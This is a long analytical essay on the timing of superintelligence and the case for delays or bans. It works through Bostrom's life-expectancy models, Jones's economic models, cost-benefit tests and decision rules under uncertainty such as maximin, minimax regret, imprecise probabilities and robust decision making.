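In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that describing a 97% risk as acceptable would "risk being highly misleading", because the model shows only what happens to average life expectancy. The paper also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and Bostrom says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

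The 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it matters mainly for a permanent ban. A conditional ban is closer to a delay, like postponing the operation until a better surgeon arrives.

### The price of a delay

To compare launch dates, Bostrom adds the years people can expect to live before the launch to the years they can expect afterwards:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

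Here t is the delay in years, p is the probability that a launch after that delay kills everyone, m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly death rate after one (1/1,400). The term e^(−m₀t) is the share of people alive today who survive until the launch.

If the starting risk is 20%, the median estimate of the concerned camp in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years per person. A five-year delay that cut the risk to 2% would be worthwhile. About 88% of people would survive the wait, so adding the 4.7 years expected during the wait gives a total of 4.7 + 0.882 × 0.98 × 1,400, or about 1,215 years. If the same cut took ten years, only 78% would survive the wait, and the total would be about 1,077 years, which is less than launching now gives.

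The table repeats the calculation for 0.12%, the skeptics' median, again assuming that the delay reduces the risk by nine-tenths.

| Expected remaining years per person | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,120 | 1,398 |
| Wait five years | 1,215 | 1,240 |
| Wait ten years | 1,077 | 1,099 |

On the skeptics' estimates, waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by almost 160 years per person, because far more people would die during the wait than the extra safety could be expected to save. Even if a delay removed the 0.12% risk entirely, it would be worth waiting only about 18 days.

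In this model, waiting another year increases people's expected years of life only if it lowers the risk by at least roughly two percentage points. A long ban is therefore beneficial only if the risk starts high, and MIRI's proposed treaty might last for decades. A 20-year ban that eliminated the danger completely would give people more expected years than an immediate launch only if the risk today were above about 38%. For a 40-year ban, the threshold is about 61%.

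But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which comes to about 200 million deaths annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model gets the average length of life right but puts far too many deaths in the early years, since most people alive today are young enough to survive the next ten years.

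At the actual death rate, the ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 2% would give about 1,280 expected years, clearly more than launching now. The death rate would rise somewhat as today's population aged, but launching now would be better only if nearly a fifth of people died during those ten years. Using the actual rate makes less difference for the skeptics, for whom removing the whole risk would still justify a delay of only about two months.

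### What moves the answer

The best delay depends on how quickly safety research makes progress. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If p₀ is the starting risk and r is the rate at which it falls, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year. Very slow progress doesn't repay the wait, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Long delays are best at moderate speeds, or when the starting risk is extremely high.

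In Bostrom's model, the best launch date usually comes well before the danger has gone. If a 20% risk fell tenfold every five years, the best time to launch would be after three years, when the risk would still be about 5%. Bostrom also tries models with staged progress and safety tests, and many of these favour a short pause once the system exists.

Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, generally favours longer delays. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as one today, so most of the 1,400 years count for little. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below about 44%, rather than 97%. The ten-year delay in the example, which was clearly a net loss without discounting, roughly breaks even. Discounting can instead favour launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better as well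 as longer, because someone who discounts wants the improvement to start soon.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom allows for this with a power function, but his middle setting assumes only a mild effect. Suppose someone would risk at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining years. If a power function also describes how they value much longer lives, they should accept at most a 42% risk to go from 40 years to 1,400. Someone who would risk at most 20% to double their remaining years should accept up to 68%. Both thresholds are high, but well below 97%.

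Averages also hide the fact that delay helps some people and harms others. In Bostrom's formula, a person with 60 years left gains from the ten-year delay, which raises their life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,170. A person with ten years left loses even from the five-year delay, which lowers their life expectancy to about 836 years, because they have a 39% chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom notes that the poor and the sick also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A government that gave priority to the worst off would therefore have a reason to wait less.

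### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different result in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he considered all the people who could live if humanity survived and eventually settled other parts of the universe. Every year of delay in settling them wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the available resources, while extinction would waste all of them. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

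That calculation leaves out the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that other causes carry a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year and that superintelligence would remove that risk. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting for a tenfold reduction in the risk from AI. The middle column uses Bostrom's 2026 formula, and the right-hand column counts only whether humanity survives.

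| Risk if launched now | Life expectancy of people alive today | Survival of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 16 days | 13 months |
| 1% | 4.5 months | 9 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 95 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 203 years |
| 30% | 14 years | 326 years |

If the other dangers came to 1% a year, the delays in the right-hand column would be a tenth as long. Even then, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept a delay of about 20 years to reduce a 20% risk to 2%. So two people who agree on all the facts may disagree about a decades-long ban because only one of them counts people who do not yet exist.

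This argument doesn't support a permanent ban. If superintelligence can eventually be made safe, never building it would leave humanity exposed to other dangers and might limit future generations so drastically that the ban would be an existential catastrophe. On an impersonal view, the strongest case is therefore for a ban that legislators can lift.

Few people hold either view in its pure form. One commenter on Bostrom's paper reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months for purely self-interested people, while people willing to make that sacrifice would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. Every "launch now" result in that version of the model became a delay of at least four years. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend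 on giving future people almost no weight.

The most disputed point in the discussion was whether people care about future generations. One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A defender replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future. Birth rates are falling, governments spend most of their money on the living, and participants in one psychological study did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in a straightforward way. This evidence suggests that few people give future generations the full weight that "Astronomical Waste" does. It doesn't show that people give future generations no weight, and the rerun of the model suggests that modest concern would justify a delay of years.

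### Growth, wealth and longer lives

Bostrom counts years of life, while economists usually start from consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends heavily on a parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

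In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times their yearly consumption of about $40,000. Using AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate is greater than the risk multiplied by this ratio. At first, the growth rate is 10% and the risk multiplied by the ratio is only 6%, so people should use AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

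With γ = 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones made up both risk figures, so the useful result is how much the decision depends on them.

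In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. The alternative is to continue forever with 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is better. "Infinite consumption" stands for the largest possible economic benefit.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
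|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Economists commonly use values of γ above 1. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, whereas halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Longer life and extinction both affect people's chances of staying alive, so the limit on the benefits of wealth doesn't apply to the gain from longer life. An outsider who puts the risk at 10% should therefore oppose adopting AI on these terms if it would only make people rich, and favour it if it would also double their lifespans.

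In this model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and very little discounting, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but rises to 91% if AI halves it. It rises because the model adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each time, and halving the death rate makes the population grow faster for as long as humanity survives. This seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste" because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so refusing AI deprives every future generation of longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk.

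Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model and found that economic growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people would become richer anyway. Houlden later corrected an error in the code, and in the new version a pause is the best choice under some combinations of assumptions.

### The government's own cost-benefit test

US government agencies already value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses these values to estimate how much to spend on safety if companies build advanced AI anyway.

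Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could eliminate up to half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation the size of the present population counts. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, still without counting future generations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. It would also be zero in the central case if the risk were 0.1%, which is close to the skeptics' median.

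Jones does not evaluate a ban, but the same prices give a rough test for one. Suppose a ban cost the United States 2% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $17,000 per person. At $10 million per life, the ban would be worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowered their risk of death by more than 0.17 percentage points. This threshold is far lower than Bostrom's two points for each year of delay because the test counts only lost income and ignores the patients whom better medicine might have saved. A government that used the test would therefore need a separate estimate of the deaths a ban might cause.

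Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They object to arguments from the vast number of possible future people because these also imply that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which a democratic government can't adopt as policy. On their view, supporters of a ban would do better to show that it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

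### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

One commenter on Bostrom's paper restated the go/no-go model as a trade in which 97% of humanity, chosen at random, is killed and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the trade passes the model's test. Most people would find it monstrous. Yet anyone who gives some weight to future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild.

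Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models allow for the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

Diminishing value doesn't answer the objection, because it lowers the highest acceptable death toll in the trade and the highest acceptable risk in the gamble by exactly the same amount. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths is more relevant, but a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone is doing more than allowing deaths. The objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a policy, which Bostrom accepts, but it doesn't refute his arithmetic. Jones's models treat a 10% chance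 of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and he similarly concedes that many people's instincts would call for more caution about extinction.

### Are the benefits that large?

Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He considers it conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure relies on a guess that medicine nobody has yet developed would end ageing, and the case against delay is much weaker without that assumption. At 1,400 years, waiting ten or 20 years to cut the risk from 20% to 2% gives many fewer expected years than launching now. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, however, launching now would give 48 expected years, waiting ten years about 55, and waiting 20 years about 51.

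Forecasts give little support for either figure. The LEAP panel rated AI's importance in 2040 at about the level of electricity, and electricity did not multiply lifespans by 35. The rating averages over many possible futures, including ones without superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out Bostrom's scenario. But it suggests that an expected-value calculation should assign a probability to the 1,400 years. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of providing 1,400 years and otherwise provided 60, it would provide 194 years on average. A ten-year wait that cut the risk from 20% to 2% would then give about 157 expected years, slightly more than the 155 from launching now.

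The benefits might also reach only some people. Another commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years, which would raise humanity's average life expectancy by less than five hours. That is an extreme case, but any plan that relies on average life expectancy depends on most people getting the treatment. Other commenters pointed out that superintelligence could produce fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which Bostrom's model leaves out. Even a small chance of a very long and miserable life could cancel much of the expected gain.

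### Medicine without superintelligence

A ban would lead to fewer deaths if people could develop the same treatments without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would considerably change the best launch date. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because people would then be less likely to die in those 50 years than they now are in ten. Even halving the yearly death rate in the original example, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80, would make the ten-year delay better than launching at a 20% risk. The delay would then give about 1,220 expected years instead of 1,077.

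One critic complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow and that new treatments would take time to reach most of the world. AI less capable than superintelligence might speed up this research, which he sees as a reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

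The critic is right that the probability is missing, and without it nobody can say how many deaths a ban would cause. Supporters of a ban can reduce the harm from waiting by letting researchers train and use specialised medical AI, as long as those systems don't bring superintelligence closer.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected value has a known weakness when the stakes are vast. Bostrom illustrated it in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a dialogue whose title Eliezer Yudkowsky coined. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can make handing over the wallet the better bet simply by naming a larger reward.

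An argument for a ban can take the same form. Suppose humanity's survival would lead to another 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation. A law certain to cause 9,000 deaths would pass the test, though nobody could ever tell whether it had helped.

The usual case for a ban relies on larger probabilities. A ban with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a 5% risk would lower it by half a percentage point, which is a large reduction by the standards of public safety. But the objection does apply to someone who puts the risk at one in a million and supports a ban only because the future could be so large. That reasoning would also support opposite policies, since there is some tiny chance that a ban would stop superintelligence from saving humanity from another disaster. When both sides rely on such chances, the result depends on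 numbers that nobody can estimate.

Philosophers have proposed ignoring probabilities below some level, or putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth. Either rule would justify refusing the mugger, but both have problems. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could impose a thousand separate risks just under that level, which together would come to almost one in a thousand. If value had an upper limit, saving billions more lives would hardly count once enough lives were at stake. These problems give no reason to ignore estimates of 1% or 10%, since any sensible cutoff would be far lower.

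### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in the economics of climate change. His "dismal theorem" (2009) shows that expected losses can be infinite even if extreme disasters are very unlikely. This happens when the probability of worse disasters falls more slowly than their harm grows, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With γ = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. The expected value of a dollar saved for these disasters is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the first, 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for the second and 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 for the third. Each disaster is less likely than the one before but adds ten times as much to the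 total, so the total has no limit. People should then be willing to give up almost everything they have today to secure a little for the worst cases, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in "An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem" (2009) that this happens only under special conditions, when the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He doubted that people's preferences are like that, because they accept small risks of death every day in return for modest benefits. He also argued that societies can often learn that a disaster is developing and respond before the worst happens. Weitzman answered that capping the loss makes the total finite, but the total then depends heavily on the cap, which is hard to choose from evidence.

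On a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction by AI is limited to the deaths of people now alive. At the American value of $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. This sum is enormous but finite, so the size of the risk still matters and cost-benefit analysis still works. Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring here, since a superintelligence that overpowered humanity might leave no time to respond.

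On an impersonal view, the cap is the number of people who could ever live, and estimates of that number differ by many orders of magnitude. If the number is ten times larger, a risk reduction one-tenth as large can justify the same sacrifice. Anyone who supports a ban for the sake of future generations therefore has to defend an estimate of how many people there will be, as well as an estimate of the risk. The population estimate matters less when the reduction in risk is substantial, because a modest concern for the future is then enough to justify a delay.

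## What do decision rules that need no exact probability recommend?

A government needs a figure for the risk to compare the expected value of a ban with that of going ahead. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who have no such figure, or only a range. One argument for these rules is that many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, even after careful thought.

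### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns, each containing 100 balls that are red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Players win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most people preferred the known urn whether they bet on red or on black. No probability can account for both choices. Preferring it for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

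In Ellsberg's better-known example, a single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets just adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first pair, and it is hard to see why that should reverse the choice. The statistician Leonard Savage had made it an axiom of rational choice, called the sure-thing principle, that a shared addition should not change which bet someone prefers. When Ellsberg tested him, Savage violated the axiom too and stood by his answers.

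Ellsberg's subjects were mostly economists and decision theorists answering hypothetical questions, but later experiments also found that people prefer known odds. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that this preference is unreasonable. If a player tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, the unknown urn also gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever it contains. This works because the player can bet on either colour for the same prize. A government can't do the same with superintelligence, because it has no second bet that pays equally well if superintelligence turns out to be lethal.

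Someone who shares the majority's preference might accept a 1% risk of death from an operation that surgeons have performed thousands of times, but reject a 1% risk from superintelligence because experts dispute the figure. However, a minority of Ellsberg's subjects preferred the unknown urn, and he considered them no less reasonable. So his findings support considering whether the odds are known, but they don't show that people should always avoid unknown odds.

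### Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret

Suppose a government has to choose between a ban and going ahead, and scores the possible outcomes as in the table below. The scores are invented and assume that the ban works.

| | Superintelligence would be safe | Superintelligence would cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 |

Going ahead has the higher expected value if the risk is below 60%. Maximin, the oldest rule that uses no probabilities, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going ahead has a value of 0 and the worst outcome of a ban has a value of 40, so maximin recommends the ban.

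The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes:

α × best + (1 − α) × worst.

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist, who follows maximin, to 1 for a complete optimist. Going ahead scores 100α and the ban scores 40, so anyone with an α above 0.4 should go ahead. α describes how optimistic the chooser is, so evidence about AI does not determine it.

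Savage suggested a third rule, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same circumstances. Banning superintelligence has a regret of 60 points if it would be safe, and going ahead has a regret of 40 points if it would be lethal. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is going ahead.

Maximin and minimax regret give opposite answers because they use the scores differently. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, so raising the value of safe superintelligence from 100 to a million would not change its answer. Minimax regret depends on how far apart the scores are.

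A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change its recommendation even if the government turns that option down. Suppose the government could also devote itself to defences against hostile AI, which would score 90 if superintelligence was lethal and 0 if it was safe. The best available score in the lethal case is now 90, so the maximum regret of going ahead rises from 40 to 90. The ban's maximum regret is still 60, and the defence programme's is 100, so the rule now recommends the ban instead of going ahead.

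### Deciding with a range

Governments usually know something about the odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, analysed a rule for people who accept a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Under this rule, they calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This matches the majority's choices in Ellsberg's first example. If the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 100%, the lowest expected value of a bet on red is $0, compared with $50 for the known urn.

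For superintelligence, one possible range for the risk is 0.12% to 20%, from the skeptics' median to the concerned participants' median at the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Going ahead has an expected value of 80 if the risk is 20%, and more if the risk is lower. The ban is worth 40 whatever the risk, so going ahead has the higher expected value across the whole range.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, defines an option as E-admissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. Only going ahead is E-admissible here, because it has the higher expected value throughout the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value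 is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Going ahead passes both tests, so its supporters could defend it to anyone who accepts the scores and whose estimate lies within the range.

Averaging experts' estimates can produce an opinion that no expert holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. Suppose one adviser gives each of two dangers a 1/3 chance, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the dangers unrelated. The first adviser puts the chance of both happening at 1/9 and the second at 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the average chance of each danger is 1/2, so if the dangers were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged estimates therefore imply that the dangers are connected, which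 neither adviser believes.

A government that uses a range of probabilities still has to decide whose estimates are reasonable enough to include, so the dispute over the right probability becomes a dispute over that choice. If it includes people who put the risk at 99%, the worst expected value of going ahead falls to 1 and the ban wins. If it includes every probability from 0% to 100%, updating in the usual way will leave the range unchanged whatever the evidence.

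### If extinction scores −1,000

The first table makes extinction only 40 points worse than a ban, while a ban is 60 points worse than safe superintelligence. Many people would think this badly understates how terrible extinction would be. Suppose the government scores it at −1,000 instead. With p as the risk, going ahead now has an expected value of

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p.

This equals the ban's 40 when p is 60/1,100, or about 5.5%. The break-even point has moved from well above the range to inside it.

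| Rule | Go ahead | Ban | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | 40 | Ban |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,040 | 60 | Ban |
| Worst expected value, risk of 0.12% to 20% | −120 | 40 | Ban |

Hurwicz's rule recommends going ahead only if α is above about 0.95. E-admissibility allows either choice, since going ahead is better if the risk is below 5.5% and the ban is better if it is higher. Levi thought a rational person may sometimes have more than one permissible ranking of the options. For such cases he added further tests, including one for security, which favours the ban if security means comparing the worst outcomes. In the terms of *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, neither choice is objectively rational, but the ban is subjectively rational.

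An optimist with the same range of probabilities could reach the opposite conclusion. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for sets of probabilities, including one that favours the option with the highest best-case expected value. In the best case, a risk of 0.12%, going ahead has an expected value of almost 99, so this rule recommends it.

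Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme because it combines a person's best estimate with the worst case in the range, giving the best estimate more weight the more the person trusts it. If the best estimate is a 1% risk, going ahead has an expected value of 89, while the worst expected value is −120. The combined score is above the ban's 40 only if the best estimate gets more than about 77% of the weight. The evidence about AI is poor, so that much trust in 1% would be hard to justify. But if the upper end of the range were 5% instead of 20%, the worst expected value would be 45, and going ahead would be better however little the person trusted the best estimate.

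E-admissibility can also rule out compromises that seem sensible. Schervish and colleagues give an example along these lines. A coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. A player can choose a bet that pays $100 on heads, a bet that pays $100 on tails, or a certain $40. The rule that maximizes the worst expected value favors the $40, because the expected value of either bet could be as low as $25. Yet the $40 is the only option that isn't E-admissible, because whatever the chance of heads, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $50.

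The same can happen to a licensing scheme that scores 70 if superintelligence would be safe and −600 if it would be lethal. Going ahead is better than licensing if the risk is below 7%, and the ban is better than licensing if the risk is above 4.5%. Licensing is never the best choice, so E-admissibility rules it out. A looser rule called maximality allows it, because no single alternative is better across the whole range. Even rules that use the same range can therefore give different answers about whether a government may choose a middle course.

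### When a ban can fail

So far the ban has always worked. Suppose instead that someone might build a lethal superintelligence in spite of it.

| | Safe | Lethal, and a ban would work | Lethal, and a ban would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 for both options, so maximin no longer gives a reason to choose one over the other. Maximin ignores the middle column, which is the reason for having a ban. The same would happen with any policy if the table included extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

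One way to repair maximin is to compare the second-worst outcomes when the worst ones are equal. This favors the ban, whose second-worst outcome scores 40, compared with −1,000 for going ahead. But the second comparison applies only if the worst outcomes are exactly equal. If extinction after a failed ban scored −1,001, perhaps because people had also missed the benefits of AI beforehand, maximin would recommend going ahead, however unlikely the ban was to fail.

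Minimax regret works better on the new table. If the ban would fail, both options are equally bad and neither leads to regret, so the rule still recommends the ban.

Under the worst-expected-value rule, the choice depends on how likely the ban is to fail when superintelligence would be lethal. At a 20% risk, going ahead is worth −120. The ban is worth −64 if it has a 50% chance of failing and −168 if it is certain to fail. The rule recommends the ban only if the highest plausible chance of failure is below about 77%. A very cautious person who worries about both dangerous AI and unenforceable laws may therefore oppose the ban.

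### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

The best-known attack on maximin came from a dispute about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they should choose by maximin, and so make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin is irrational in everyday life and therefore a poor rule for choosing the principles of a society.

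Harsanyi, an economist, imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane the next day. The worst outcome of choosing New York is a poor job, while the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Anyone who consistently followed the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

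Harsanyi traces the problem to maximin's lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the flight should eventually become worth taking, but under maximin it never does. A government that applied maximin to superintelligence would have to ban it even if the risk were one in a trillion. Maximin would also forbid particle colliders and any other technology that could conceivably cause extinction.

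Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the option it recommends has about as high an expected value as the best alternative. If extinction is scored at −1,000 and the ban is assumed to work, maximin passes this test when the risk of extinction is 10%, because going ahead is worth −10 and the ban 40. If the risk is 1%, going ahead is worth 89, so choosing the ban, as maximin recommends, gives up 49 points. On Harsanyi's view, maximin adds nothing to the case for a ban, because it is reasonable only where expected value already supports one.

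One reply is that Harsanyi's example gives the traveller information that governments lack. Airlines have flown millions of times, so the traveller knows that a crash is very unlikely. Rawls recommended maximin only under special conditions. This restriction answers the charge that someone following maximin could never cross a street, but it doesn't show that superintelligence meets those conditions.

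Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. Harsanyi assumes that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to maximise average well-being. Rawls excludes probabilities because he wants to represent people as autonomous and as owing one another terms that each could accept. If Moehler is right, Harsanyi's Chicago job example doesn't refute Rawls's theory of justice. But a government deciding on a ban faces an actual gamble with a real, though unknown, probability, so Harsanyi's objection applies fully to its decision.

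Ranking options by their worst expected value over a range of probabilities avoids the objection. Suppose the Chicago job scores 100, the New York job 40 and death −1,000,000, and the traveller believes that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million. The worst expected value of the Chicago job is still about 99, so the traveller should take it. This rule is cautious about disputed odds without letting a negligible risk decide the choice, so it is more defensible than maximin for anyone who wants a cautious rule.

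### Robust decision making

All these rules start with a fixed list of options and outcomes. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, can also improve the list. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would be consistent with people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for near-term policies that do tolerably well across a vast range of plausible futures, often policies that governments can adapt later.

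*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computers to test policies rather than to improve predictions. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it does badly, and look for changes that would protect it. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), the public and decision-makers also take part, and analysts use several models instead of one.

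A small example, again with invented scores, shows how this might work for superintelligence. "Prepare" means setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and legal powers to halt development quickly.

| | AI stays ordinary | Safe superintelligence | Lethal, with clear warning | Lethal, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 60 | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Prepare | 58 | 95 | 40 | −1,000 |
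| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Preparing has little downside in the first two futures and prevents extinction in the third. It fails only in the fourth, so analysts should concentrate on that one. They might ask whether better tests could give warning, or whether governments could restrict the most dangerous experiments and allow the rest.

Choosing a robust policy still requires judgment. If "tolerable" means a score of at least 40, only the ban is tolerable in all four futures. If it means a score within 10 points of the best option, preparing is tolerable in three futures and the ban in two. Adding a fifth future in which the ban fails would leave no policy tolerable in all of them. Analysts can show people where a policy fails, but those people still have to decide which failures they could accept.

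Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for robustness when they prefer policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they doubt that a compromise between the two sides' preferred policies would work, because defences against one kind of danger can make another worse. For example, they reject limits on who can build powerful AI, but accept that such limits might help contain a superintelligence.

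They therefore recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, and list four kinds of policy that would increase it. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. The third provides direct protections, such as legal safeguards for researchers and incentives for software developers to use AI against cyberattacks. They call the first three "no regret" policies because these should help whatever happens with AI.

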